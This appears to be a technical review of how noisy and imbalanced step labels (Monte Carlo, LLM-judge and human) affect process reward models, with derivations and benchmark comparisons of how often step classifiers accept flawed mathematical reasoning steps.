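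Sampling more continuations doesn't help here either, because the original solution already reached the right answer from the flawed step, and a completer that resembles the generator will probably do so again. Ding and colleagues list this as an error their method cannot handle effectively.

In the same study, the capable completer often missed errors on problems that it could solve easily, yet solutions labelled fully correct were more trustworthy on those problems. This is probably because few solutions that reach the right answer on easy problems contain an error, so few of the "fully correct" labels can be wrong.

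### Valid first steps on hard problems

The first step of a solution often just restates the problem. Such a step is correct but brings the completer no closer to the answer, so its $r$ is roughly the completer's success rate on the problem. If that rate is 2%, all sixteen continuations from a valid first step will fail 72% of the time.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TIM-PRM*, found a related pattern in a trained classifier. They sampled 50 cases from VisualProcessBench in which VisualPRM had misjudged a step, and sorted 57 steps by type of failure. In 19 of them, the classifier had given a low score to a valid first step. They suggest that the training labels are probably responsible, because even first steps get low Monte Carlo scores on hard questions. They didn't check those labels, so this is a hypothesis, though the formula makes it plausible.

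In another six failures, the classifier gave a low score to a sound final step that stated the right answer. Label errors are a less likely cause here, because a continuation has almost nothing to add once the answer is written down, so the Monte Carlo label records whether that answer is right. The classifier may instead have learned to predict whether the answer is right and been uncertain in these cases.

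### Errors in judge labels

A judge examines the step itself, so it doesn't confuse a correct step with a solvable problem, but it can miss errors or flag errors that aren't there. Zheng et al. and Zhang et al. report judges' performance on ProcessBench. In each pair below, the first number is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the judge found the exact first error, and the second is the percentage of error-free solutions that it passed. The last column is their average, weighted by the number of solutions of each kind.

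| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Solutions judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 63 / 97 | 46 / 93 | 39 / 93 | 37 / 91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 70 / 91 | 54 / 77 | 46 / 58 | 45 / 66 | 42% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 82 / 95 | 78 / 79 | 61 / 55 | 56 / 68 | 32% |
| o1-mini | 89 / 98 | 84 / 95 | 80 / 96 | 75 / 92 | 15% |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which Zhang and colleagues used to label training data, is lenient. It accepts more than 90% of error-free solutions from every source but finds the exact first error in only 37% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The other 63% include solutions where it flagged the wrong step as well as those it accepted. The figures for both Qwen-family judges, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and QwQ-32B-Preview, come from a majority vote over eight verdicts, so labels based on a single verdict may be worse.

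Not all judges are lenient, though. On OlympiadBench, GPT-4o and QwQ-32B-Preview wrongly reject more than 40% of error-free solutions. The best judge in the table, o1-mini, makes fewer errors of both kinds. All four models date from 2024, and stronger models have since appeared, so a current judge would probably do better than most of those in the table.

If the noise ratio in Ding and colleagues' study means what it seems to, all four judges beat Monte Carlo labels on the same benchmark, without the correct answers that Monte Carlo labelling requires. Zhang and colleagues found that the two methods placed the first error at the same point in only about 40% of 860,000 solutions, so at least one method was wrong on most of the rest.

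The judge may be lenient partly because it reads the claim before checking it. Kuang and colleagues argue that when a step describes a graph as a parabola, a model tends to accept this even if the image shows something else. They therefore train their own verifier to generate open questions about the image, such as what shape the graph has, before comparing the answer with the step.

Leniency is harder to measure outside mathematics. In *Critic Experience Bank*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate websites and phones. They labelled each action in two ways, with a fixed rule that compares it to a reference action and with a language model as judge. The two labels agreed on 74% to 82% of actions, and in most disagreements the rule rejected an action that the judge accepted.

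But the researchers designed the judge to be permissive and to accept valid alternatives to the reference action, so the rule is probably wrong in some of these disagreements. A high agreement rate is also easy to reach when most actions fail the rule. In one experiment on the website data, only 19.4% of actions passed, so a judge that rejected every action would have agreed with the rule about 81% of the time.

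### Errors in human labels

All of these comparisons treat human labels as correct, but people also make mistakes, especially on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the ProcessBench solutions, almost all because no three of up to five annotators agreed. The rest, less than 1%, were discarded because the annotators found no error in a solution with a wrong answer.

Among the solutions that remained, the first three annotators all agreed on 95.9% of the error-free GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Based on these figures, an average of about 1% of annotators disagreed with the final label in the first group and about 17% in the second. These rates exclude the most disputed cases, which had already been removed, and the annotators had reference solutions to help them. Doctoral-level mathematicians working without reference solutions had been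 slow and hesitant.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining labels may be wrong, particularly on olympiad problems. VisualProcessBench also has some incorrect labels, which Kuang and colleagues set aside when they sorted VisualPRM's failures, but they don't say how many there were. Prospective PRM800K labellers had to agree with the researchers on 75% of test questions to be accepted, but this doesn't measure the accuracy of the finished labels.

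Errors in the benchmark labels make the measured error rates of the automatic methods less certain, but there are probably too few of them to explain those rates. Three annotators had to agree on every ProcessBench label, and Monte Carlo labels disagree with these agreed labels about half of the time.

### Errors that are not random flips

Theories of noisy labels often assume that each label flips independently with the same probability. Li and colleagues assume this to derive an explicit formula, but note that the real error rate differs from step to step. The evidence above shows that it varies systematically with the difficulty of the problem, the strength of the completer, and the position of the step.

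An example with invented numbers shows how much problem difficulty can matter. Suppose 15% of steps are flawed in both an easy and a hard set of problems, and the completer writes eight continuations from each step.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success from a correct step | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of success from a flawed step | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Correct steps labelled flawed | almost none | 43% |
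| Flawed steps labelled correct | 99.6% | 15% |
| All steps labelled flawed | 0.06% | 49% |
| Share of "flawed" labels that are wrong | almost none | 74% |

If the two sets are mixed in equal parts, nearly all the "flawed" labels come from hard problems, and about three quarters of them are on correct steps. Almost all the flawed steps in easy problems are labeled "correct". Real problems are less extreme, but Ding and colleagues found the same tendency with their more capable completer.

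A stronger completer is more likely to reach the right answer from both correct and flawed steps, so on a given problem it labels fewer correct steps as wrong but more flawed steps as correct. The same model can be too weak for one problem in a dataset and too strong for another. Ding and colleagues conclude that the completer's ability should match the problem's difficulty, and they use self-confidence to check whether it does.

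Label errors depend on a step's position because less work remains later in a solution. On hard problems, correct early steps are the most likely to be falsely labeled "flawed", since the completer still has to solve nearly the whole problem. False "correct" labels are common at the first error and just after it, until the completer can no longer recover from it. In solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, false "correct" labels can continue to the last step.

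Errors also cluster within a problem. If the reference answer is wrong, the labels penalise every correct step that leads to the right answer and reward steps that lead to the reference answer. Ding and colleagues got worse results when they added certain synthetic problems, and suspect that many of these had incorrect reference answers or no solution. Running more continuations on such a problem would repeat the error.

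Judge errors are also systematic. All four judges in the table find the first error less often as problems get harder, and most also accept error-free solutions less often. Both automatic methods are therefore least reliable on hard problems, where human annotators also disagree most.

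## What do imbalance and wrong labels do to a classifier trained with cross-entropy?

Class imbalance raises a classifier's scores but, given enough data, doesn't change how it ranks the steps. Wrong labels don't change the ranking either if the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the step is flawed or correct. Monte Carlo labels don't meet this condition because their errors also depend on the problem and the completer, so a classifier that learns them perfectly can rank a flawed step above a correct one.

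### Imbalance with correct labels

Suppose a classifier cannot tell a group of steps apart, and a share $p$ of them are correct. If it gives them all the score $r$, its average loss on them is $-p \log r - (1-p)\log(1-r)$, which is smallest at $r = p$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a classifier trained with cross-entropy therefore learns the probability that a step is correct in a population with the training set's base rate.

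Bayes' rule shows where the base rate enters. Write $x$ for everything the classifier reads and $\pi$ for the share of correct steps in the training set. Then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{P(x \mid \text{correct})}{P(x \mid \text{flawed})} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first term on the right is the evidence from the step itself. The second is the same for every step. It is log 9, or about 2.2, when 90% of the training steps are correct, and zero when the training set is balanced. Moving from 90:10 to 50:50 therefore divides the odds that each step is correct by nine. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so it becomes 0.5. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.92, and 0.5 becomes 0.1.

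Subtracting a constant from every log-odds doesn't change the order of the steps, so best-of-N selection by the minimum or the last step's score picks the same solution as before, but selection by the product can pick a different one. Suppose one two-step solution has step scores of 0.99 and 0.60, and another has 0.78 for both steps. The second solution is selected because its product is 0.608, compared with 0.594 for the first. Subtracting 2.2 from each log-odds lowers the second solution's product to 0.080 and the first's to 0.131, so the first is selected instead.

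The shift matters most when developers use a fixed threshold. Suppose the evidence term follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, centred on +2 for correct steps and −2 for flawed ones. A randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen flawed one 92% of the time. After training on a balanced set, a threshold of 0.5 accepts 16% of flawed steps and rejects 16% of correct ones. After training on a 90:10 set, the same threshold accepts 54% of flawed steps and rejects 2% of correct ones.

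That result minimizes mistakes on a 90:10 mix. It gets 7% of steps wrong, whereas a threshold of 0.9 would get 16% wrong. A classifier can thus have a high rate of false acceptance even when it has minimized its loss correctly.

The ratio of correct to flawed labels is 27 to 1 in VisualPRM400K-v1.1 and about 2.2 to 1 in VisualProcessBench. If nothing else differed, a score of 0.5 on the test set's scale would correspond to about 0.93 on the training scale. Li and colleagues choose their threshold on held-out data, which compensates for most of such a shift. But the problems and generators also differ, so the evidence term changes and the correction is only approximate.

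### Rare and varied errors in a finite dataset

In a finite training set, imbalance can leave too few examples of some kinds of error. Suppose 1% of flawed steps divide by an expression that might be zero. A balanced set of 10,000 steps would contain about 50 examples of this error, but one with 3.57% flawed steps would contain three or four. The classifier can hardly learn to recognize the error from so few examples, and a step with this error looks much like thousands of correct ones, so it gets a high score. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the ranking is wrong. But the number of flawed steps matters as well as their proportion. VisualPRM400K-v1.1 has roughly 113,000 steps labeled flawed, so it would contain over a thousand examples of this error if the labels were right.

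Imbalance also lets a classifier lower its loss without using the content of the steps. A classifier that gives every step a 0.5 probability of being correct has an average loss of 0.69. If 3.57% of steps are flawed, giving every step a probability of 0.964 instead reduces the loss to 0.15, a drop of more than three quarters. On balanced data, no constant probability has a lower loss than 0.5 does.

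In *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier with plain cross-entropy on versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy fell from 45.5% to 41.6% to 36.8% as the ratio between the largest and smallest class rose from 50 to 100 to 200. Several effects contribute to this drop. The log-odds shift alone lowers accuracy on a balanced test, and researchers usually make this dataset more imbalanced by removing images, which leaves less data overall.

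Agrawal and colleagues argue that training step classifiers with cross-entropy on imbalanced labels makes them give high scores to plausible but flawed steps. One of their controls supports this only weakly. They trained an existing classifier further with a pointwise loss on data built from pairs of one positive and one negative step, so the two classes should be balanced. The classifier's false acceptance rate on PRMBench fell only from 69.3% to 67.0%. If imbalance were the main cause, balanced data should have lowered the rate much more. The control is inconclusive, though, because many of the negatives were later steps from the same solution, which may be true but come too early. The extra training may also have been too brief to undo the original training.

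### Wrong labels with fixed flip rates

Let $a$ be the chance that a flawed step gets the label "correct", and $b$ the chance that a correct step gets the label "flawed". *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) uses this model, with one flip rate per class. Among steps that are correct with probability $p$, the share with the label "correct" consists of correct steps that kept their label and flawed steps that lost theirs:

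$$\tilde p = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same linear relationship. With noisy labels, a classifier trained with cross-entropy learns $\tilde p$ instead of $p$.

If $a + b$ is less than 1, the line slopes upwards and the ranking survives. At exactly 1 the labels carry no information, and above 1 the ranking reverses. The scores also shrink into the range from $a$ to $1-b$. A step that is equally likely to be correct or flawed no longer scores 0.5 but

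$$\tilde p = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}.$$

With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.05$, scores run from 0.40 to 0.95 and the right threshold is 0.675. A threshold of 0.5 would accept every step whose true probability of being correct exceeds 0.18, including steps that are four times as likely to be flawed as correct. If the two flip rates are equal, the right threshold stays at 0.5.

Under fixed flip rates, the only problem is the decision threshold. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) makes this point for separating gamma rays from other particles in telescope data.

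Finding the threshold requires knowing $a$ and $b$, which usually can't be inferred from noisy labels alone. Suppose 60% of the labels in some group of steps are "correct". This could happen with no noise and $p = 0.6$, in which case the classifier should accept the steps, or with $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.05$ and $p \approx 0.36$, in which case it should reject them.

*Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that the best classifier can be learned without knowing the noise rates only when there are two classes of equal size, which is rare in step data. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes a corrected loss, introduced by Natarajan and colleagues in 2013, that equals the clean loss on average, but its formula contains both noise rates. A small set of human labels would be one way to estimate them.

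### Flip rates that vary from step to step

Monte Carlo labels have no single $a$ and $b$. When the rates depend on the step, the formula becomes

$$\tilde p(x) = a(x) + \big(1 - a(x) - b(x)\big)\,p(x),$$

which is the two-class case of an equation in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022). Two steps with the same $p$ can now get different scores, and two steps with different $p$ can change places.

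In the earlier example of easy and hard problems, a flawed step on an easy problem got the label "correct" 99.6% of the time, and a correct step on a hard problem only 57% of the time. A classifier that matched these label frequencies perfectly would score the flawed step 0.996 and the correct step 0.57, so any threshold that accepts the correct step also accepts the flawed one.

Under the any-success rule with eight continuations, a step is more likely than not to be labeled "correct" if the completer's chance of success from it exceeds 8.3%. With sixteen continuations, the figure is 4.2%. A perfect learner with a decision threshold of 0.5 therefore classifies steps by whether the completer's chance of success exceeds that figure, rather than by whether the step is sound.

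The damage should be smaller in best-of-N selection than in error detection with one global threshold. Best-of-N compares solutions to the same problem, so if scores partly reflect the problem's difficulty, that shifts all the candidates' scores together. Flip rates still vary within a problem, since a completer recovers from some errors more easily than others.

General guarantees are harder to obtain when the chance of a wrong label varies between examples. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) notes that earlier work proved consistency only for noise with fixed rates. Consistency means that the classifier approaches the best possible one as the amount of data grows.

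### Both defects together

When flawed steps are rare, even a low rate of mislabeling correct steps can make many of the "flawed" labels wrong. Suppose again that 40% of flawed steps are labeled "correct" and 5% of correct steps are labeled "flawed". If 100 of 1,000 steps are flawed, 60 of them are labeled "flawed", along with 45 of the 900 correct steps, so 57% of the 105 "flawed" labels are right. If only 30 steps are flawed, 18 of them are labeled "flawed", along with about 48 correct steps, so only 27% of the "flawed" labels are right.

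| Truly flawed steps | "Flawed" labels | Share of these that are right | Share of all labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 325 | 92% | 78% |
| 100 | 105 | 57% | 92% |
| 30 | 66.5 | 27% | 94% |

Overall label accuracy rises as the "flawed" labels get worse, so it is a misleading measure of label quality for imbalanced data. The label counts also understate the imbalance. In the last row, 3% of steps are flawed, but 6.65% are labeled "flawed".

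The 5% flip rate does more harm than the 40% rate because it applies to 970 correct steps rather than 30 flawed ones. Halving the 5% rate would raise the share of "flawed" labels that are right from 27% to 43%, while halving the 40% rate would raise it to 33%.

The two defects also add up in the classifier's scores. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier trained on clean labels rejects a step only if the evidence against it outweighs the base rate, which takes a log-odds of $\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$. With fixed flip rates below one half, the evidence must also overcome a second amount,

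$$\log\frac{0.5 - b}{0.5 - a}.$$

With the rates in the example, this is log 4.5, or about 1.5. The table applies both shifts to the normally distributed evidence used above. Each figure is the share of flawed steps that a classifier with unlimited training data would accept at a threshold of 0.5.

| Flawed steps in training data | Correct labels | 40% and 5% flip rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 40% |
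| 10% | 54% | 80% |
| 3% | 77% | 93% |

If $a$ reaches one half, every score is at least 0.5 and the classifier accepts every step. Hard Monte Carlo labels reach that level for any flawed step if the completer recovers from it more than about one time in twelve. All the classifiers in the table rank steps equally well, so a developer with a few hundred human labels could undo most of the loss by moving the threshold. Real classifiers are trained on less data, and their label errors are less regular, so they also rank steps less accurately.

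### Label noise in the gradients

Li and colleagues analyse how class imbalance and wrong labels affect individual training updates. They compare an ideal "teacher" classifier, which outputs the true probability $q$ that each step is correct, with a "student" trained on labels. Both take the dot product of a weight vector and a feature vector $\phi$, the language model's internal representation of the step, and apply the sigmoid function. For a step with label $Y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the student's weights $w$ is $(q_w - Y)\phi$, where $q_w$ is the student's score.

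Suppose the student has already reached the teacher's weights. With correct labels the gradients average to zero, and their mean squared size is

$$q(1-q)\,\|\phi\|^2.$$

This is largest at $q = 0.5$. Li and colleagues treat it as the amount of information in a step, since a label that the teacher could have predicted teaches little. Now flip each label with probability $\eta$. The mean squared size becomes

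$$\big[(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q) + \eta\big]\,\|\phi\|^2.$$

Wrong labels multiply the informative term by $1-4\eta$ and add a noise term $\eta$ that doesn't depend on $q$. The table gives the values for $\eta = 0.1$, leaving out $\|\phi\|^2$.

| Teacher's probability $q$ | Correct labels | Informative term with flips | Noise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.1 |
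| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.029 | 0.1 |

Noise dominates on steps that are almost certainly correct, which make up most of an imbalanced training set. The exact split between information and noise is harder to interpret, because the "informative" term turns negative once $\eta$ exceeds 0.25, even though labels with 30% random flips still contain information.

Flips also shift the average gradient at the teacher's weights from zero to $\eta(2q-1)\phi$, which the squared size doesn't show. Training therefore pulls confident scores back towards 0.5, consistent with the straight-line formula above.

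The analysis makes the strong assumptions that the features stay fixed, that a logistic model on those features is exactly correct, and that both classes have the same constant flip rate. Monte Carlo labels violate the last assumption. The formulas also describe the classifier only at the end of training.

They use a related argument to explain why a random quarter of VisualPRM400K-v1.1 gives nearly the same results as the full set. Their bound on the excess loss has one term that shrinks with the number of labelled steps and another that shrinks with the number of updates, and label noise enlarges the second. They conclude that noisy gradients limit training more than a shortage of data does. The bound alone can't establish this, because its constants are unknown. Systematic label errors would also keep the full set from giving much better results, because extra data with the same errors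 brings the classifier closer to the wrong target.

### Memorising wrong labels

A large network can memorize individual labels as well as learn averages over many similar steps. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang et al. (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 images with random ones, and several networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. On ImageNet, a network reached 95% training accuracy with over a million random labels in 1,000 classes. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks fitted those too, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

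Networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) found this on small image datasets. It also found that regularisation such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, can hinder memorisation without hurting what the network learns from real data. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, uses gradients to explain why general patterns are learned first. Examples that share a pattern push the weights in the same direction, while randomly mislabelled examples push in conflicting directions and largely cancel out. Once the network fits the shared patterns well, the mislabelled examples account for most of the remaining loss.

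Networks don't always fit right labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition, computing every update from the whole training set. The networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than right ones from the start, but they still learned the addition rule. With 80% of labels wrong, keeping only the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights gave almost perfect test accuracy. Step classifiers train on small batches, so the finding about speed may not carry over to them.

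Pretrained language models resist random errors for longer. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to find names in text, using training data with some wrong labels. After learning the task, BERT trained for a long time before it memorised the wrong labels.

But the resistance has limits, as *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) shows with three models that classify reviews as positive or negative.

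| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With unlimited data, two equally common classes and equal flip rates, even 40% label noise would not change the classifier's decisions at a threshold of 0.5. The drops in the last column therefore come from finite data, memorisation or unstable training. Llama-2's score rises at 30% noise, which suggests that single figures in the table are uncertain by a few points.

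Random flips also do less harm than realistic errors. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) found that accuracy dropped by only about 10% with 70% randomly injected noise, but by up to 35% with 50% noise from automatic labelling rules. *NoiseBench* (2024) found that models began fitting real annotation errors immediately but fitted simulated errors only later, probably because real errors follow patterns. Monte Carlo errors also follow patterns, such as low scores for first steps on hard problems. A step classifier therefore probably learns many of these errors as general rules, and stopping training early won't prevent that.

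Memorising the isolated errors is probably less of a problem for step classifiers, because developers often train for a single pass over the data. When Li and colleagues trained on a random quarter of their data for four passes, performance fell slightly towards the end, which fits memorisation but could also be ordinary overfitting to correct labels. Memorised errors also need not destroy the underlying skill in a reasoning task. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that language models trained on sums, some of which had wrong answers, still computed the intermediate results when they gave a memorised wrong answer.

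Imbalance makes the wrong labels harder to find. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) point out that methods for noisy labels favour examples with a low loss, while methods for imbalance emphasise those with a high loss. In the example with 30 flawed steps, a classifier that gives every step a 0.97 probability of being correct has a loss of 3.5 on each "flawed" label and 0.03 on each "correct" one. Discarding the high-loss steps would remove all 18 flawed steps that have the right label. Giving the high-loss steps more weight would amplify those 18 right labels, but also about 48 wrong ones. Ren and colleagues conclude that a training set with both imbalance and wrong labels needs a small set of clean, unbiased examples to guide training.

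## Do trained step classifiers accept flawed steps, and what does it cost?

Most trained step classifiers accept flawed steps. On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, released by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, accepts 95.4% of correct steps but rejects only 30.7% of flawed ones. Some classifiers have the opposite bias. On a similar benchmark, Skywork-PRM-7B rejects 93.0% of flawed steps but accepts only 22.7% of correct ones. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math models. Class imbalance therefore can't be the whole explanation for false acceptance. The harm from accepting flawed steps depends on both the error rates and how developers use the scores.

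### Accuracy on correct and on flawed steps

*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,995 test solutions, built in much the same way as those in PRMBench. GPT-4o inserted errors into correct solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked that each error was plausible and of the intended type. The errors cover six kinds of reasoning, such as splitting a problem into parts and combining earlier conclusions.

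Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of correct steps accepted, then the percentage of flawed steps rejected. The PRMBench figures come from Song et al. and Agrawal et al. ThinkPRM and GenPRM are generative, and the last three rows are general-purpose models prompted to judge steps.

| Model | PRMBench | Separation | Socratic-PRMBench | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4 / 30.7 | 1.18 | 90.8 / 42.9 | 1.15 |
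| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 / 21.2 | 0.90 | 87.3 / 35.7 | 0.77 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0 / 13.0 | 0.52 | no figure | |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | no figure | | 73.3 / 56.0 | 0.77 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 30.1 / 79.7 | 0.31 | 22.7 / 93.0 | 0.73 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3 / 50.9 | 0.99 | no figure | |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3 / 73.9 | 0.70 | no figure | |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 / 58.2 | 1.16 | 83.0 / 57.5 | 1.14 |
| QwQ-32B | no figure | | 83.9 / 63.1 | 1.32 |
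| o3-mini | no figure | | 82.6 / 69.0 | 1.43 |

The separation columns are a calculation from the published rates. They estimate how well a model tells the two classes apart, whatever its threshold. Suppose the scores of correct and flawed steps follow normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of correct steps accepted}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of flawed steps accepted}),$$

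where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Guessing gives a separation of zero. Moving the threshold changes both shares but not $d$. Real scores are only roughly normal, so small differences in $d$ mean little.

On Socratic-PRMBench, ReasonEval-7B accepts 64% of flawed steps, Math-Shepherd-7B 44% and Skywork-PRM-7B 7%, yet the three separate correct steps from flawed ones nearly equally well. If Skywork's threshold were low enough to accept 87% of correct steps, as ReasonEval does, it would accept about 66% of flawed ones. The classifiers seem to differ mainly in their thresholds.

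The Qwen classifier separates flawed steps from correct ones better, but still not well. With a separation of 1.18, it would accept 28% of flawed steps and reject 28% of correct ones at the threshold where the two error rates are equal.

Redundant and circular steps, which aren't always false, make up about 28% of the flawed steps in PRMBench. Even if the Qwen classifier accepted all of these, it would still have to accept about 58% of the other flawed steps to reach its overall acceptance rate.

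### Classifiers that reject too many steps

The Skywork result on PRMBench may partly reflect how the researchers ran the model. Its accuracies of 30.1% and 79.7% correspond to a PRMScore of about 37, close to the 36.2 that Song and colleagues list beside them. But in their main results the same classifier scores 65.1, nearly the same as the Qwen classifier's 65.5. The researchers probably used different thresholds or read the model's output differently in the two evaluations. Li, Yu and colleagues ran the open classifiers with the PRMBench software, so their result isn't fully independent.

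But other evidence shows that Skywork-PRM-7B rejects many correct steps. Zhang and colleagues found that it passed 82.9% of ProcessBench's error-free solutions from GSM8K, but only 31.9% of those from OlympiadBench and 41.9% of those from Omni-MATH.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested several classifiers on 800 solutions to competition problems. The solutions came from a model that often corrects its own mistakes. OpenAI's o1 and human annotators labelled the steps.

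| Classifier | Correct steps accepted | Accepted steps that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Math-Shepherd data by Yang and colleagues | 99.4% | 61.3% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B, as released | 37.6% | 86.3% |
| Trained on PRM800K by Yang and colleagues | 96.3% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 97.2% | 63.4% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 35.1% | 93.6% |
| Yang and colleagues' own | 80.6% | 85.0% |

The two classifiers trained on Math-Shepherd labels have opposite biases. One accepts almost every correct step, but nearly four in ten of the steps it accepts are flawed. The other rejects most correct steps.

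### Newer classifiers on harder proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested both classifiers and prompted models on much harder material. Three leading models of 2025 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematical experts labelled all 1,860 steps and judged 58% correct. They marked a step as incorrect if it lacked justification or relied on an earlier error.

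The main results give the average of the two accuracies, $A$, and their harmonic mean, $F$. The accuracies themselves are then

$$A \pm \sqrt{A^2 - AF}.$$

The formula doesn't show which accuracy belongs to which class. For the models below, the higher accuracy almost certainly belongs to correct steps, given the biases the paper describes and the Qwen classifiers' results elsewhere.

| Model | Type | Correct steps accepted | Flawed steps rejected |
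|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | classifier | 87% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | classifier | 89% | 22% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | prompted | 98% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | prompted | 97% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | prompted | 97% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted | 88% | 79% |

The separation of the 7B Qwen classifier is about 0.55 here, less than half its value on PRMBench. The 72B version has an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the equivalent task in Hard2Verify.

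Two newer classifiers also performed poorly. ReasonFlux-PRM-7B had accuracies of 93% and 13%, so if it shares the common bias, it almost certainly accepts most flawed steps. UniversalPRM-7B was more balanced, at 80% and 48%. Skywork-PRM-7B averaged 38.5%, which is worse than guessing, so on this material it accepted flawed steps at a higher rate than correct ones.

### Monte Carlo, judge and human labels as training data

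Zhang and colleagues compared labels by training classifiers on four datasets: Math-Shepherd, their own Monte Carlo labels, labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge, and the human labels in PRM800K. Each pair of ProcessBench scores gives the percentage of first errors the classifier found and the percentage of error-free solutions it accepted.

| Training labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
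|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 46.4 / 95.9 | 18.9 / 96.6 | 7.4 / 93.8 | 4.0 / 95.0 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, their own | 860,000 | 62.3 / 91.2 | 35.2 / 71.9 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 12.1 / 54.4 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 44.0 / 99.0 | 33.5 / 94.8 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 22.3 / 95.4 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best average with the fewest solutions. They also worked best on olympiad problems, although PRM800K contains only MATH problems.

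A classifier can have a low first number because it accepts errors or because it flags a correct step before reaching the error, which also counts as a failure to find it. The classifier trained on Math-Shepherd passes 95.0% of error-free Omni-MATH solutions, so it seldom flags anything and probably accepts most of the errors. The classifier trained on Zhang and colleagues' own Monte Carlo labels wrongly flags 45.6% of the error-free solutions, so it probably often flags correct steps before the error in flawed solutions too. Its 12.1% therefore doesn't mean that it accepts 88% of first errors.

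Zhang and colleagues' comparison of Monte Carlo and judge labels is the most informative, because both cover the same 860,000 solutions. Training on the judge labels instead of the Monte Carlo labels raises the share of error-free Omni-MATH solutions that the classifier accepts from 54.4% to 95.4%, and nearly doubles the share of first errors that it finds. Monte Carlo labels do better only on GSM8K, where the completer can solve most problems.

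The classifier trained on judge labels is even more lenient than the judge. It finds fewer errors from every source. On Omni-MATH, for example, it finds 22.3% of them, while the judge finds 36.6%. Some of that gap may exist because the judge had eight votes per solution in the test, and some because the classifier has 7 billion parameters and the judge has 72 billion.

### Why the same kind of label can produce opposite biases

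A classifier can learn either bias from Monte Carlo labels, depending on whether the completer mostly fails on the problems or mostly recovers from errors. This could explain the difference between Zhang and colleagues' two Monte Carlo classifiers. Math-Shepherd uses problems from GSM8K and MATH, while Zhang and colleagues' own dataset has about 500,000 problems and may include many that the completer could seldom solve. But the generators, completers and amounts of data also differ, and nobody has checked the labels in both datasets against human labels.

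The choice of completer affects the step labels. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen and a Llama model on the same reasoning data and used each to label the same 1,000 solutions. The two completers gave the same hard label to only 79% of the steps, and they agreed less often on longer solutions.

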